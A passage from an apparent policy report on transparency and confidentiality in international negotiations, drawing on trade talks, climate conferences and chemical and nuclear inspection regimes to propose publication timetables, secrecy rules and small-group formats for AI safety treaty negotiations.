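The restriction did not keep the papers from the press, so secrecy mostly disadvantaged people who had no contact in a delegation. The report reached Kanth's newsletter. Polity's *Trade ministers meet in Cameroon for critical WTO reform talks* (2026) reported on internal documents that Reuters had seen, which showed the US resisting a detailed plan that the EU, Britain and China supported. According to Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, the director-general released a draft package on 17 March, nine days before the conference, and described it as "not consensus documents". The text then changed again, and Reuters' *WTO Talks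 Near Deal on Reform Roadmap Amid US-India E-Commerce Deadlock* (2026) relied on a copy of the new version while ministers were still meeting.

Ministers ran out of time and sent the reform talks back to Geneva, as MLex's *Ministers to continue e-commerce, WTO reform talks in May* (2026) reports. India and the United States were also deadlocked over customs duties on digital trade, so it would be unfair to blame the restricted papers. The process has since become more open, at least towards members. In July, Kanth, who had been very critical in March, credited the new General Council chair with making it more transparent and inclusive. In October, according to the WTO (2026), facilitators reported on their consultations before a "transparency session" for members.

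### Late openness: the EU–US trade talks

The Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) is the best test of what happens when negotiators become more transparent after opposition has formed. A consultation on its investment chapter drew 150,000 replies.

Talks began in July 2013 on the understanding that each side would keep the other's documents confidential. The European Commission published summaries and position papers, but not the legal wording it proposed. EU governments did not officially release the negotiating mandate, their instructions to the Commission, until October 2014, long after a copy had leaked. By then campaigners had spent more than a year telling Europeans what the agreement would contain, and their favourite example was chlorine-washed American chicken. The Commission could deny that it would accept such imports, but it had no published legal text to support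 the denial.

A new trade commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, moved towards greater openness in November 2014. That month the Commission also decided that commissioners and its most senior officials would disclose their meetings with lobbyists. On 7 January 2015 it released eight of the EU's proposed legal texts, a day after the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, closed an inquiry by urging it to be more open. The Commission later published more proposals and reports on each round of talks, but kept tariff offers secret.

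The Commission could publish only its own side of the negotiation. The United States did not release its proposals, and without them outsiders could not assemble the *consolidated text*, which combines both sides' wording and is the best guide to where a deal might end up. Legislators could eventually read it in guarded rooms. All members of the European Parliament gained access under an agreement of December 2015, and German legislators gained it in February 2016, at the economics ministry in Berlin. The Germans could read for two hours at a time, had to hand over their phones, and could take notes but not tell voters what they had read.

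Such a room helps legislators decide how to vote, but not explain their decision. They could not use what they had read there to disprove false rumours or to explain any alarm it caused them.

On 2 May 2016 Greenpeace Netherlands published 248 pages of the consolidated texts. Readers could now see the American positions and how far apart the two sides were. Malmström called the alarm over the leak a "storm in a teacup" because the papers contained bargaining positions, not results. She was right about their contents, but her explanation would have been more convincing if the two governments had published the papers alongside it.

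Publishing legal texts did not calm the protests. In October 2015, nine months after the first release, between 150,000 people (the police estimate) and 250,000 (the organisers') marched in Berlin against TTIP and the EU's agreement with Canada. A petition against both agreements collected more than three million signatures. Large marches followed in seven German cities in September 2016.

By then the talks were failing. In August the German economics minister, Sigmar Gabriel, said they had in effect collapsed, because 14 rounds had not produced agreement on any of the 27 chapters. The last round took place in October, and Donald Trump's election the next month ended serious work. In 2019 the EU's governments declared the mandate obsolete.

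### Secrecy until the end: the Trans-Pacific Partnership

The twelve countries that negotiated the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), including the United States and Japan, agreed to keep their negotiating papers confidential for four years after the treaty took effect or, if it never did, for four years after the last round. In the United States, several hundred official advisers, mostly from business, could see American proposals, and members of Congress could read the text in a secure room. Everyone else had to rely on leaks, such as the versions of the intellectual property chapter that WikiLeaks published in 2013 and 2014.

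The negotiators of the Trans-Pacific Partnership finished on 5 October 2015 and released the full text a month later. The twelve governments signed it in February 2016. An American law passed in the summer of 2015 required at least 60 days between publication and signature, so people could read the treaty before their governments committed to it, but too late to change it.

The treaty then stalled in Congress, as Putnam's two-level game would predict. Both main presidential candidates opposed it in 2016, Congress never voted on it, and Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017. The other eleven countries suspended 22 provisions, many of them intellectual property rules the United States had wanted, and in March 2018 signed the rest, which is now in force.

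### Did openness make the difference?

The two agreements were too different to conclude that secrecy helped, even though the closed talks ended in a signed treaty and the more open ones did not. Access to the American market gave smaller Pacific countries a strong reason to accept American terms, whereas the EU was an equal that could refuse them. Transatlantic tariffs were already low, so the negotiators spent much of their effort on food standards, regulation and public purchasing, which voters notice and officials find hard to trade away. TTIP negotiators also had less time before Trump's election.

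The two sides held eight more rounds after the Commission began publishing its proposals, so publication did not quickly end the talks. The dispute over public purchasing would have existed even without publication.

The marches also don't prove that openness increased opposition, which was already growing before January 2015. Polling by YouGov for the Bertelsmann Foundation found that the share of Germans who thought TTIP was a good thing fell from 55% in 2014 to 17% in 2016. In the United States, where the government was not publishing its proposals, support fell almost as steeply, from 53% to 18%. Something other than the publication of EU texts must explain much of that fall.

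The cases support only limited conclusions. One party can publish its own proposals without the other's consent. Confidential texts leak when enough people care about them, and readers then see them without an explanation. Opening up late does not win back people who have already decided that the negotiators are hiding something. Neither case shows whether TTIP would have fared better if the Commission had published its proposals from the first round.

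Support for more openness extends beyond opponents of trade agreements. R Street Institute's *Reasonable transparency reform for trade negotiations* welcomed a 2017 resolution by a coalition at the UN's Internet Governance Forum because people who disagreed about free trade had supported it.

### What AI summits have published in advance

The organisers of the 2023 Bletchley summit released their programme about two weeks before it opened, and a list of the attending governments and organisations the day before. They published the declaration as a finished text on the first day. The best step was the British government's request that leading AI developers publish their safety policies. The developers did so on 27 October, five days before the summit, so researchers could at least compare the policies before the ministers met.

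Later hosts did not build on this. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments appeared in Seoul with 16 companies already named, and India also presented the New Delhi commitments in final form. Journalists obtained a draft of the Paris statement shortly before that summit, and campaigners criticised it for saying too little about safety, but the French hosts had not asked for comments.

Governments have been more open with drafts in an AI negotiation that produced binding obligations. The Council of Europe committee that wrote the first international treaty on AI published three versions of the text during 2023, even though it had moved the drafting into a group that NGOs could not attend. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty in May 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. Because critics had the drafts, they could complain in detail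 before adoption that governments had weakened the treaty's rules for private companies.

Early publication matters even more for company pledges than for treaties, because no parliament has to ratify a pledge. If a company promises to stop development when risks become "intolerable", independent testers need a chance to ask who decides what is intolerable before ministers publicly praise the promise.

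### A minimum timetable for Geneva

The WTO counts its deadlines forward from the day it circulates a document. A summit host should count backwards from the day of the decision, or the papers may come out after it. For the Geneva summit on 21–22 June 2027, a workable minimum would be:

| Date | What the hosts publish |
|---|---|
| January | Agenda, outline with the open choices marked, names of the drafters, rules for invitations |
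| From January, monthly | The drafters' meetings with companies and other lobbyists |
| April | First full draft; draft company commitments |
| 17 May | Revised draft with disputed wording in brackets; provisional list of participating organisations |
| 14 June | Text as it then stands, with every change since May marked |
| 22 June | Final text, the governments that endorsed it, and the companies behind each commitment |
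| By the end of July | A record of the official sessions, after delegations have had two weeks to correct it |

This leaves out opening positions. Any government may publish its own, as the EU did, but concessions would be harder if the host forced every government to do so. For the same reason, the bracketed draft need not name the country behind each alternative. Readers need to know that a 30-day and a 90-day inspection period are both still possible, but they can comment on either without knowing who proposed it.

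The hosts will have to withhold some material, such as details of a model's dangerous capabilities. They should mark each omission, give a general reason and set a date when the restriction ends unless someone renews it. They should apply the same rule to informal papers, because negotiators facing a publication deadline for official drafts will be tempted to circulate unofficial ones.

A week is enough for a final review of a non-binding declaration. For an AI safety treaty, a better minimum would be the 60 days between publication and signature that American law required for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, in addition to publishing earlier drafts, because the treaty will constrain legislators for much longer.

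## What AI safety talks must keep confidential

Some of the evidence in AI safety negotiations is more dangerous than the leaked transatlantic trade papers, which embarrassed negotiators but could not be used to hurt people. A test report might describe how testers got past a model's safeguards, and an attacker could follow the same steps. Other evidence, such as training methods and model *weights* (the numbers a model learns in training), belongs to companies. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Governments also have secrets, including what their intelligence agencies know about foreign AI projects.

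AI safety talks cannot do without the United States, China and a handful of AI companies, so these participants can demand secrecy as a condition of taking part. A tariff agreement, by contrast, can usually survive the loss of a middling member. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate track for indispensable countries and companies. Suspicion between the countries makes it harder to share information. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, accuses some countries of seeking strategic advantage through export controls and technological blockades. A delegate who believes this may take a request for test data as an attempt to spy.

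The technology can also change while delegates are still talking, which is one reason Velasco and her co-authors want technical meetings between the annual summits. This pace of change means many secrets matter for less time. A method of bypassing one model's safeguards may be worthless once the company withdraws that model. The four years of confidentiality agreed for the Trans-Pacific Partnership would cover several generations of AI models.

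### Closed meetings

Confidentiality can mean closing a meeting, so that outsiders don't hear what each side offers, or keeping evidence secret. Reasons for one don't justify the other. For example, delegates can negotiate in private over a draft rule that has been published. Ministers can also debate a report in public while its dangerous sections stay secret.

The political scientist David Stasavage (2004) used game theory in *Open-door or closed-door?* to work out when closed meetings help. Voters can't be sure their negotiator shares their goals. If they are watching, she can prove her loyalty by refusing to compromise, even when she knows a compromise would serve them better. In a closed meeting she has no audience, so she can concede a point or admit that her experts are unsure. But a negotiator who secretly favours an industry can also serve its interests unnoticed.

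Stasavage derived four hypotheses from his model and found support for them in eighteenth-century disputes about whether parliaments should debate in public, and in a recent dispute about the EU's Council of Ministers. These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show how often openness makes negotiations fail. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* presents another model with a similar result. In it, unskilled negotiators bargain more aggressively when the people they represent can watch, out of a desire to look skilled rather than out of loyalty.

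Opening official meetings to the public may also just move the bargaining elsewhere. *Negotiating with your mouth full* (Kleine and Huntington, 2024) uses data on EU Council meetings from 1990 to 2019, including the informal breaks, when nobody takes minutes. Ministers used these breaks much more over the period, especially at lunch, and often discussed controversial subjects in them. Use of the breaks was correlated with reforms that made formal meetings more transparent, and with ministers' worries about Eurosceptics at home. These correlations don't prove that transparency caused the shift, but they suggest that a live stream of the plenary might not show how governments reached a deal.

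There is also good evidence against closed talks. In *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman ran an experiment in which people bargained and could send public or private messages. When they had to compete, they used private messages to seek favours from whoever held power. When the experimenters made all messages public, competition fell and the outcomes were more equal. The players had no voters at home, so the experiment tests favour-seeking but not the posturing that Stasavage worries about.

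Something similar may happen between governments, which first try to settle WTO disputes in private consultations. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* examines product-level trade flows after these disputes and argues that privacy lets governments strike deals at other countries' expense. In the hypothetical inspection treaty, countries A and B would be tempted to do this to country C.

Negotiating in private also makes mistakes harder to catch. If diplomats define a "powerful model" by the computing power used to train it, an outside engineer could quickly explain how a company might get around the definition, but only if she can see it. People who can't see a negotiation also tend to believe the worst account of it, as the transatlantic trade talks showed.

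Both sides of this argument are mostly right, because they concern different stages of the talks. Delegates need privacy while they trade concessions, but outsiders need to see the text before it is final, on a timetable like the one proposed for Geneva. An organiser can therefore close the bargaining sessions and publish drafts between sessions. Governments whose consent is required but who aren't in the room also need, at a minimum, a prompt record of what changed and why.

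### Secret evidence and the disclosure dilemma

*Secrets in Global Governance* (Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, 2020) gives the best account of why governments with evidence that international rules have been violated so often keep quiet. Publishing the evidence would let others punish the violator, but it may also have what Carnegie and Carson call an *adaptation cost*, because other people change their behaviour in ways that hurt whoever published. During the wars in Yugoslavia, for example, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders had the graves destroyed. Carnegie and Carson call the choice of whether to publish a *disclosure dilemma*, which a government faces only when publishing has both a benefit and a cost.

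AI companies face the same dilemma. A company could prove its model is safe by publishing every test, but competitors would learn from the results. If it publishes only its conclusion, others have little reason to believe it.

Carnegie and Carson propose an international body that can keep secrets. It would receive the evidence privately, have its own experts check it, and publish the conclusion without the sensitive details. By their count, almost half of international organisations have some process for handling confidential material. Their separate article, *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), tests the idea on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They assembled new data on the intelligence governments gave the agency and examined every known case of nuclear proliferation. After the agency improved its protection of secrets, governments shared more intelligence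 and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

The increase in sharing is more convincing than the fall in the number of suspected facilities. The agency strengthened its protection mainly in the 1990s, when the Cold War had just ended and inspectors were gaining wider rights of access. Either change could have caused the fall.

Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that a government choosing which secrets to share can steer inspectors towards its rivals and away from its friends. Under an AI treaty, the United States could share what it knows about Chinese laboratories but not American ones, and China could do the reverse. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, agrees that sharing intelligence creates risks for both intelligence agencies and inspectors, but considers it critical to verification. Inspectors should at least be able to choose some targets without relying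 on a government's intelligence.

### How chemical and nuclear inspectors protect secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors into ordinary chemical plants, whose owners have plenty to hide from competitors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. Its rules are in a treaty annex, OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, and a longer policy, which OPCW (2017) revised. An inspection goes roughly like this:

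1. The OPCW and the government agree in advance which areas, records and samples at the plant the inspectors may see.
2. On arrival, the government can point out equipment that it considers sensitive and irrelevant. Inspectors may ask only for what their task requires.
3. Site plans and photographs needed only for that plant can stay there under lock and key.
4. Before the team leaves, the government gets copies of what it is taking. Confidential information that the government hasn't received a copy of can't leave the site without its consent.
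5. The government assigns its information to one of three levels, according to whether a leak would be merely prejudicial, substantially damaging or seriously damaging.
6. The inspectors' report contains only facts relevant to compliance. If necessary, the OPCW rewrites it in a less sensitive form before sending it to anyone else.

All member governments still routinely receive each other's declarations and general reports on the inspections, so they don't have to take everything on trust. The confidentiality policy even lists inspectors' clothes as a possible source of information, because they can pick up traces of chemicals. Inspectors may have to change clothes before or after a task. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. If there are signs of a leak, the director-general must investigate, and a special commission hears cases that involve both a government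 and the organisation. The commission's members practised conciliation and arbitration on a mock case in 2024, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024).

Much of this would transfer to AI. Inspectors could test a model on the company's computers and leave with the results but not the weights. A chemical inspector's main finding, whether a plant made a banned substance, is rarely dangerous to read, but an AI inspector's may describe something harmful that the model can do.

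Nuclear inspectors use a similar method called *managed access*, in which a government can cover or remove sensitive items as long as it still answers the inspectors' question. The United States, a leading advocate of inspections in other countries, wanted this protection too. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the papers the government sent to the Senate with its own inspection protocol, includes an arrangement that specifies some, but not all, of the measures it would use to protect national security information.

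The IAEA's confidential reports to member governments leak regularly. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* relied on one in 2026. Iran, whose nuclear sites Israel and the United States had bombed, told the agency it was worried about misuse of information on its programme and about an American offer of up to $20 million for such information. An AI treaty body that sends a report to 100 governments should assume that journalists will have it within days and leave out anything too dangerous for them to read.

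Publishing conclusions without the evidence also requires people to trust the organisation. In 2019 a leaked paper by an OPCW inspector disputed how gas cylinders had reached two buildings in Douma, Syria. The OPCW stood by its finding that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon there, and its investigators later blamed the Syrian air force. But Russia and Syria spent years using the leaked doubts to attack the inspectors. If the original report had described the dissenting view and explained why the team rejected it, the leak would have done less harm.

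### Advisers with security clearance

Since 1974, American law has required trade negotiators to consult committees of outside advisers. The advisers obtain security clearances, read confidential American proposals and comment while the government can still change them. They can't tell their own organisations what they have read. Once negotiators reach an agreement, each committee writes a report on it, which the government publishes.

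Critics say industry dominates the system. In 2014 The Washington Post found that 480 of the 566 advisers (85%) came from companies and trade associations. Negotiators do need to know which rules would hurt which exporters, and unions and environmental groups have their own committees. But much of the detailed work happens in the industry committees. In 1999 a federal court ordered the government to try to find environmental members for the committees on wood and paper products, which had none.

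A clearance silences a critic only temporarily. The labour committee published a long report against the Trans-Pacific Partnership in December 2015, but by then the text was final. Until the text came out, union advisers who thought the government was ignoring them couldn't ask their members to pressure it.

AI negotiators could use cleared advisers if they changed two things. First, companies should have a minority of the places, perhaps a third, and the treaty budget should pay the other advisers for their time. Second, the treaty body should issue the clearances, because a government that vets its own critics can find reasons to refuse them, and a campaigner from Kenya has little chance of getting an American clearance. The OPCW already notifies a country at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that country, and the same procedure would reassure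 governments here.

### Scientific panels

A panel of scientists can sometimes give the public a useful conclusion without the dangerous details, but deciding who else should get those details is difficult. In December 2011, an American biosecurity board advised two journals to publish the conclusions of experiments that had made bird flu spread more easily between ferrets, but to leave out the details needed to repeat them. Health officials and some scientists had good reasons to see those details, but nobody had a working system for sharing them only with those people. After reading revised manuscripts, the board reversed its advice in March 2012, by 12 votes to 6 for one of the papers, and the journals published both.

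The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after Bletchley, mostly avoids this problem. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contribute to it by summarising published research. They can describe a risk and the strength of the evidence for it without publishing instructions for causing harm. Since 2025 they have also issued shorter updates between the main reports because AI changes quickly. But they depend on what companies and governments choose to release, and readers can't tell whether an unpublished test would have changed a conclusion.

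The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the same limitation. Its 40 members serve as individuals and must disclose conflicts of interest. The General Assembly asked them to assess existing research on non-military AI but gave them no power to demand a company's test results. Neither body has a confidential channel like the OPCW's, so neither could check whether a particular model had passed a treaty's tests. A treaty would need a separate group of technical experts who can see the secret results, sign a public conclusion and publish their disagreements.

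### Sorting an invented clause

Suppose the three governments in the invented treaty agree that no company may release a model above a certain threshold until inspectors have tested it for serious dangers. Each part of the clause, and of the work it leads to, needs its own level of secrecy:

| Part | Who sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Public at once | Voters can't judge the clause without it, and it doesn't help an attacker |
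| Threshold | Public at once | Companies can't obey a rule they can't read |
| Test method: subjects, pass marks, who does the testing | Public at once | Outside experts can find gaps |
| Test method: the actual questions | Cleared representatives only, none from AI companies | A company could train its model to pass, and some questions are hazardous |
| Results: pass or fail on each subject | Public later: on release, or after 60 days if that is sooner | The company has time to fix a fault before attackers hear of it |
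| Results: the harmful answers themselves | Governments only | Officials may need them to prepare defences |
| Inspection findings: did the company follow the rules? | Public later, after 30 days | The company can correct factual errors first |
| Inspection findings: weaknesses in its security | Governments only, in summary | A thief could use the details |

If the threshold is published, a company can build a model that falls just below it. Governments should address this by letting inspectors call in models near the threshold rather than by keeping it secret, because secrecy would also keep companies that want to comply from knowing how.

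A "governments only" rule would share the details of a company's weak security too widely, because a rival government may be the most likely to steal from the company. Inspectors should leave those details at the company, as chemical inspectors leave site plans at the plant, and tell governments only how serious the problems are and whether the company has fixed them. Country C should get the same summary as Countries A and B, even though it has no AI companies.

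Suppose a model fails one of 12 subjects on 1 March. The cleared representatives learn of the failure that week and can check whether the questions were fair. The company repairs the model, which passes a second test on 10 April. When the company releases it on 15 April, the public learns about both tests. If the inspectors published only the second, every model on the market would appear to have passed the first time, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the tests were finding any problems.

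### Reviewing claims of secrecy

People also use secrecy to hide embarrassing facts. After an American bomber crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board sued the government, which refused to show the accident report to the court because the plane had carried secret equipment. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it contained many details about poor maintenance but very few about the equipment. An AI company could similarly describe an embarrassing test result as a security risk.

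The OPCW's policy forbids governments from using confidentiality to conceal a violation. A government also can't keep a fact out of the preliminary findings if, after full consultation, the inspectors still consider it relevant. These rules protect well against cheating but do little for the public. If a government sets no end date, its information stays classified indefinitely. The OPCW needs that government's written consent to declassify it, and publishing it takes another decision. Under the WTO's rule, by contrast, a government has to keep renewing its request to restrict a paper, or the paper becomes public.

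An AI treaty could combine the OPCW's protection with the WTO's expiry dates:

- Whoever wants to withhold a passage states in writing what harm its release would do.
- A reviewer with no stake in the company or its competitors reads the passage itself, not just the claim, and can order a summary.
- The restriction ends after six months unless the reviewer accepts a new reason.
- The treaty body publishes how many claims each company and government made, and how many the reviewer rejected.

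A harder case is a violation that would be damaging to announce. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicity can weaken international rules, because it shows governments how many others are cheating and makes the cheating look more threatening. That risk may justify a few weeks' delay while governments prepare a response, but it is a poor reason for silence about a model that people are already using.

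Inspectors must also be free to say that they could not inspect. When the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that the agency had not yet visited an underground enrichment site at Isfahan and did not know its status, Iran's mission in Vienna called his comments "deeply troubling" and warned against disclosing sensitive information, according to Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*. Iran had reason to fear for the site's security after the bombing. But if a government or company can keep secret that it blocked an inspection, the public can't tell whether an AI model was found safe or never inspected.

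## Negotiating in small groups without shutting out the rest

If 190 governments each speak for three minutes about one clause, a single round takes nine and a half hours, compared with one hour for twenty governments. Large negotiations therefore nearly always move the hardest wording into a small group. The governments left outside may refuse what the group produces, as African ministers threatened to do in Seattle. An organiser can make refusal less likely by changing how the group's members are chosen and what everyone else learns before the decision.

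### The Green Room after Seattle

Complaints about the WTO's Green Room began before Seattle. Perez-Esteve dates them to the first ministerial conference, in Singapore in 1996. The members started reviewing their practices in February 2000. Two years later, the chairman of their General Council set out some principles for the new Doha round of trade talks, and the committee in charge of the round endorsed them. The resulting practice works roughly like this:

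1. The chair announces that a consultation will take place.
2. A government that thinks it should be there contacts the chair or the secretariat.
3. The chair talks to delegations singly, then in twos and threes, then in a group of 20 to 30.
4. The chair reports the results to all members.
5. Only the full membership decides.

None of this is binding. A chair who calls an unannounced meeting breaks no rule, and a government can ask for a seat but has no right to one. The second step also favours governments with staff in Geneva who notice the announcement in time.

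Perez-Esteve reports fewer complaints since 2002, which is mildly encouraging, though governments may have stopped complaining because they gave up. Some were dissatisfied from the start. In April 2002 a group of developing countries that included India, Egypt and Kenya asked for firmer rules for ministerial conferences, including one requiring drafts to show every side's position wherever members disagreed. Australia, Canada, Switzerland and others replied that detailed rules would make consensus harder to reach, and the practices stayed voluntary. The quarrel in March 2026 over a facilitator's 12-page report on WTO reform showed how much the fourth step still depends on who writes the report.

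### Copenhagen, 2009

The UN climate talks work by consensus because governments have never agreed on a voting rule. The Copenhagen conference in December 2009 was supposed to complete two years of negotiation, but by then one of the two working groups had a text of nearly 200 pages, with thousands of brackets around disputed wording.

According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), the Danish hosts had prepared a shorter text and reportedly shown it to selected countries in November. The Guardian published a leaked 13-page draft during the first week, and *Tempers rise over Danish text at climate summit* (Miller, 2009) describes developing countries as fuming over it. In the second week, the hosts announced that they would table two texts of their own, and objections to this took up a whole day. Delegates then agreed to work only from the working groups'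 texts.

The next night, the negotiators argued about whether to form a "friends of the chair" group, which is much like a Green Room. Their presidents and prime ministers were already in the city, having dinner with the Danish queen.

On the last day the leaders did the bargaining themselves. Khor counts 26 countries in the room, while the American delegation put the number at about 30. The leaders agreed on a short document, the Copenhagen Accord, and President Obama announced it to the press before flying home. At three in the morning, the Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, gave the full conference an hour to read it. Many delegations were seeing the text for the first time, according to a case study by the Harvard Kennedy School. Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan attacked it. After a session of nearly 13 hours, the conference merely "took note" of the Accord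 and let countries sign up to it individually.

Most of the small countries wanted to adopt the Accord. The spokespersons for the small island states, the least developed countries and the African Group all supported adoption. Grenada's prime minister had taken part in the leaders' talks, and its delegate defended the process as "sincere and legitimate". So the small group was fairly representative. The Accord failed because any determined minority could block a consensus, and the hosts had given this one good reason to be angry, with a secret draft, a press announcement and only an hour to read the text.

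The refusal did less damage than it seemed at first. Within a year, more than 140 countries had declared support for the Accord, and over 80 had submitted targets or other plans.

### Cancún, 2010

A year later Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, chaired the next conference, in Cancún. Delegates arrived expecting another secret draft. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2010), she repeated every day that "there is no Mexican text" and that all governments were welcome at all meetings. In the second week she paired ministers from developed countries with ministers from developing ones to work on the main disputes. Regular "stocktaking" sessions gave governments and campaign groups the same news at the same time.

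Espinosa still used small meetings, including some she called herself. Raman, a critic of the outcome, points out that the Mexican presidency put together the two final drafts and presented them without brackets. The Danes had tried something similar, but the Mexicans did it after nearly two weeks in which delegations could follow the work and give their views to the people doing it.

Bolivia objected to the result. Espinosa recorded its objection and declared the agreements adopted, saying that "consensus does not mean that one country has the right of veto". Most of the room gave her a standing ovation.

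For *The 'power of process'*, Monheim (2016) interviewed 55 negotiators, UN officials and organisers. He argues that power and interests hardly changed between Copenhagen and Cancún, so the way the hosts managed the talks explains much of the difference in outcome. Their management probably did matter, but other things had changed too. At Cancún, expectations were lower, only 22 heads of state and government spoke, and negotiators feared that a second failure would end the UN process. Much of the Cancún text also came from the Copenhagen Accord. In his earlier thesis, Monheim (2013) compares two more pairs of talks, Seattle with Doha and Cartagena with Montreal. In all three pairs, the successful talks came second, when participants could already see from the earlier failure what to avoid.

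Espinosa could overrule Bolivia because a climate agreement works nearly as well without it, but a chair of AI safety negotiations could not overrule the United States or China.

### The Vienna setting

Countries met in Cartagena and Montreal to negotiate a biosafety treaty that covers trade in genetically modified organisms. The talks collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in early 1999, partly because of uneven representation. More than 100 developing countries had agreed to share one spokesperson, while the Miami Group, which also had one, represented only six countries, including the United States, Canada and Argentina.

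According to Chee's *The 'Cartagena/Vienna setting'*, the chairman, Colombian environment minister Juan Mayr, gave the seats in the small group to blocs of like-minded countries instead of picking governments himself. The developing countries got four speakers and the Miami Group two. The EU, the Central and Eastern Europeans, the Central American and Caribbean countries, and a "Compromise Group" started by Norway and Switzerland got one each. Each speaker could bring two advisers, whom the bloc also chose.

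This came too late for Cartagena, but Mayr developed it at informal talks in Vienna that September. According to BRIDGES Weekly Trade News Digest (1999), about 300 people came from more than 115 governments, with 70 from other organisations. For the first two days the blocs met separately, which mattered most to the developing countries because they had no other chance to meet between sessions. On the third day the blocs talked to one another. For the last two days Mayr chaired a discussion of what each side needed and kept the disputed wording out of it.

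Delegates sat with their bloc instead of in alphabetical order, so a spokesperson could turn round and consult the people behind. Spokespersons drew coloured balls from a bag to decide the speaking order. In Montreal they drew teddy bears, because the balls were hard to find. Any government could attend the drafting groups. Campaigners and companies listened to the Vienna talks over loudspeakers in the next room, and in Montreal they and the press sat in the main sessions. The talks produced a treaty, which governments adopted on 29 January 2000 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 12–19 March 2008*, 2008).

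Chee works for the Third World Network and admires the method, but she gives public pressure the main credit for the treaty. She also reports that the drafting groups had no interpreters, so everyone had to work on an English text. She says the largest bloc had to hold its own meetings in the main hall without microphones, and delegates shouted to be heard.

Another weakness of blocs is that a government may disagree with its bloc's spokesperson. The Compromise Group sensibly did not require its members to agree, and when they differed, each could put its own view to other delegations.

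Suppose 60 governments are negotiating the invented treaty clause on how many days inspectors get to test a new AI model. They might form five blocs: the United States and its closest partners, China and its partners, the EU, other countries with AI companies or chip factories, and countries that mainly use the models. If the last and largest bloc has four speakers and the others have two each, a round of three-minute statements takes 36 minutes instead of three hours. The other 48 governments sit behind the 12 speakers and hear everything. The chair lets each bloc meet alone before each round, and sends any new wording to all 60 governments overnight, in their working languages, so that no one has to approve a text on the day they first see it.

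Secret evidence about how a particular model fails its tests would still have to be discussed in a smaller group, because someone in 60 delegations will leak it.

### Drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has already had to decide who may watch governments draft an AI treaty. For the first two years, civil society observers took part in every meeting of the expert committee that did the preparatory work, according to Verfassungsblog (2023).

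A new committee then took over negotiating the text. It set up a drafting group open only to potential parties to the treaty, meaning states and the EU. Press reports revealed the change in January 2023, but the official record, the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023), dates the decision to September 2022. The ICC (2023), an international business federation, reports that the United States proposed the arrangement and that Canada and Britain spoke in support. It also says the committee never formally approved the motion by consensus, which conflicts with the official record.

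The reported American reason was "to avoid countries' positions becoming public". The civil liberties group Statewatch quoted those words from the news site Euractiv in *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*, when publishing the first draft of the treaty and governments' comments on it. The committee's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, instead said that outsiders had already shaped the early work and that involving them did not mean opening every discussion to them.

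In return, Schneider also offered to have the full committee meet, with observers present, before and after each drafting session. Within days of a session, everyone would receive the new wording with an explanation of the changes, and could propose alternatives. This offer went further than the WTO's practices for governments outside a Green Room meeting.

Six observer organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials, asked the committee to reconsider, or at least to let them watch in silence. Four member states sympathised, but the committee upheld its decision. A joint statement of protest followed later that month, described in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention*. A letter followed in July, when ECNL regretted in *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) that even some of the Council's own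 participants could not attend the drafting. The Center for AI and Digital Policy objected more sharply in *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy* that countries outside the Council of Europe could draft the treaty while European civil society could not.

The text did get weaker on the point campaigners cared about most. An early draft covered public bodies and private companies alike. The final treaty requires governments to apply its principles to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, each government can choose between applying the principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Activities that protect national security are exempt.

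It is much harder to show that closing the negotiations caused this. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that the United States was pressing to weaken the whole treaty, and the Europeans wanted an American signature. They would have had to choose between that signature and a stronger treaty even with campaigners in the room. Campaigners also attacked the drafts published during 2023, without success. By being excluded, they lost the chance to hear the arguments for each change and answer them before governments had settled, and to tell voters which government had given way.

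Silent observers would have defeated the American purpose if they had reported what they heard. As a compromise, the observers could have chosen three of their group to sit in, on condition that they reported the arguments without saying which government had made them.

### A restricted track for advanced AI

Velasco and colleagues, a group led by Oxford researchers, proposed the best-developed plan for the AI summits in January 2025. It would split the series into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the most capable systems and admit countries according to criteria such as AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, expert talent and regulation. The leading AI companies could attend as observers. Track 2 would discuss AI in the public interest with a much wider set of countries.

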